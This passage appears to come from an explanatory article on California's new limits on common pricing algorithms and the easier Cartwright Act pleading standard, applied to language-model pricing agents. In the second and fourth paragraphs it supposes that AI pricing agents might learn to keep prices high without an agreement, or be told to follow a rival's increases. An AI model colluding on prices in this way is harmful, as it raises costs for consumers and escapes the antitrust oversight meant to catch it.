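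The definition would probably cover Tian's optimiser if two competing firms used it, because the optimiser draws on both sellers' records. The law does not cover a firm that builds its own pricing agent. It is less clear whether it covers two firms that separately set up agents on the same commercial language model. Both would be using the same software and looking at each other's prices, but the model's developer might not know that they were competitors.

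California's law doesn't make a common pricing algorithm illegal in itself. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* argues that a violation still requires a conspiracy or coercion, so the law may not prohibit much that the Cartwright Act didn't already. It may also not address the central difficulty, which is that two agents could learn to keep prices high without an agreement.

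The change to court procedure may matter more. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a complaint under the Cartwright Act now only has to make a conspiracy plausible and need not include facts that tend to rule out independent action. This applies to every conspiracy claim under the Act, not just those about algorithms. Morgan Lewis expects more cases to survive an early motion to dismiss, but says it is unclear whether federal courts will apply the easier standard.

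A case that gets past this stage can give the plaintiffs access to internal records. For language-model agents, those could include prompts, plans and every revision of the pricing advice, far more than most human managers write down about why they raised a price. The records might show a firm telling its agent to follow a rival's increases, or only advice as harmless-looking as Tian's. The possibility of disclosure would also give firms a reason to keep fewer logs, although reviewers need those logs to catch a bad update.
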